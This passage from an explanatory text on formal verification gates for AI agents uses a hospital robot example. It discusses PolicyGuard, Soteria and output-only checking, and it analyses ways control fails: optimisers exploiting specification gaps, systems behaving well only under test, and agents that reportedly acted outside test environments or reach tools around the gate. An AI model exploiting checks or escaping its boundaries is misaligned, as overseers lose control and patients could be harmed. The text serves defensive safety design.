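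A gate also needs a record of what happened before the call. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that the same call can be correct after one conversation and wrong after another, for instance if the customer confirmed the change in only one of them. A checker without access to the conversation will sometimes be wrong, however good its logic is.

*PolicyGuard* therefore has a second language model read the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist. It either approves the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. This works better for a reply like "Yeah, I suppose so", which a logical formula can't interpret, but the decision comes from a model that may make mistakes or be tricked. A formal gate could use a model only to decide whether the customer had confirmed, and do the rest by logic. The guarantee would still depend on that one judgement, just as the guarantee for Arkin's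 aircraft depended on its classifier.

#### Checking the whole plan

Blocking a single call can leave a task half finished. Suppose R2 takes down H2's old drip and then tries to start a new one, but the gate blocks the call because the nurse hasn't authorised it. H2 is left without a drip, even though every call that ran obeyed the policy.

*Soteria* (2026) avoids this by checking a plan before any of it runs. It uses Dafny to try to prove that the plan meets the conditions for using each tool, can't get stuck halfway, and complies with the policy however it unfolds. If R2's plan didn't allow for a missing authorisation, this check would reject it while the old drip was still running.

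The proof relies on each tool having a contract that states what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. If the contract says that the pump always starts when R2 sends the command, the proof will be wrong on a night when the pump jams. The contracts are a small world model, though they contain no probabilities.

### Verifying only the outputs

These gates work the same way regardless of how the language model chose its action. Dalrymple's gatekeeper and Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-carrying code apply the same principle to AI that may be far more capable than people. In their 2024 definition, Dalrymple and colleagues attach the guarantee to the AI agent together with its surrounding hardware and software.

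The main argument for checking only the outputs is that it leaves much less to verify. Suppose a network recommends a dose of a painkiller. Verifying the network requires proving that it will recommend a safe dose for every patient it might see, while a program that checks the output only has to check one dose for one patient. The hospital can also replace the network with a larger one without changing the checking program.

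Behaving well only during tests doesn't help a system, because every real output has to pass too. If the output is itself a program with a proof, the hospital can keep the program and switch off the AI that wrote it. None of this requires progress in understanding neural networks, which is a considerable advantage given how little anyone can prove about large ones.

#### Outputs whose effects are hard to model

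A dose has a limited range of effects that doctors know a lot about, but the effects of advice are harder to predict. Suppose R2 leaves the night nurse a note saying that H2 is comfortable and doesn't need checking before six. Even if the note is true when R2 writes it, whether it causes harm depends on what the nurse does after reading it and on what happens to H2 in the meantime. The verifier would therefore need a set of the nurse's possible reactions, and someone would have to decide which ones to leave out.

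Code can also change what people do. An AI could write a program that sorts the pharmacy's orders by urgency and prove that it sorts them correctly. But if nurses learn that urgent orders come first, they may start marking every order urgent. The proof would still be correct, but patients who urgently needed medication would wait longer.

Harm can also build up over several outputs. If a drug stays in the body for eight hours, three doses that are each within the limit could add up to an overdose. The check would have to track earlier doses, as a shield tracks the water in the tank.

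#### Outputs from a capable optimiser

A more capable AI is also better at finding whatever the specification leaves out. This is Goodhart's law again, and checking the outputs doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one in a million of the plans that pass the check exploits a gap in the specification. A system that chose a passing plan at random would hardly ever pick one of these. A system that compared ten million passing plans would find about ten, and if exploiting the gap made a plan score better, it would probably choose one.

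The specification and the verifier are the same in both cases, and only the search has improved. A hospital could therefore keep its old check when it installed a better network, but a good record with the old network would be weak evidence that the check was still adequate. The overseers would have to search for gaps at least as thoroughly as the new network does, perhaps with the help of another AI.

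A limit on sedation would rule out keeping H2's pain score low by sedating the patient, but someone has to think of sedation first. Nobody needs to understand the network to check its outputs, but the specification has to be correct for every output the network might produce.

#### Effects that bypass the check

Output checking also assumes that the AI has no other way to affect the world. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had acted outside their test environments, which is evidence that boundaries people assume are secure can fail. If R2 can also reach the pump through the hospital's network, a proof about the gate doesn't protect H2.

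Most of such a boundary, unlike a learned model's weights, is ordinary software that people can specify and verify, as Klein and colleagues did with seL4.
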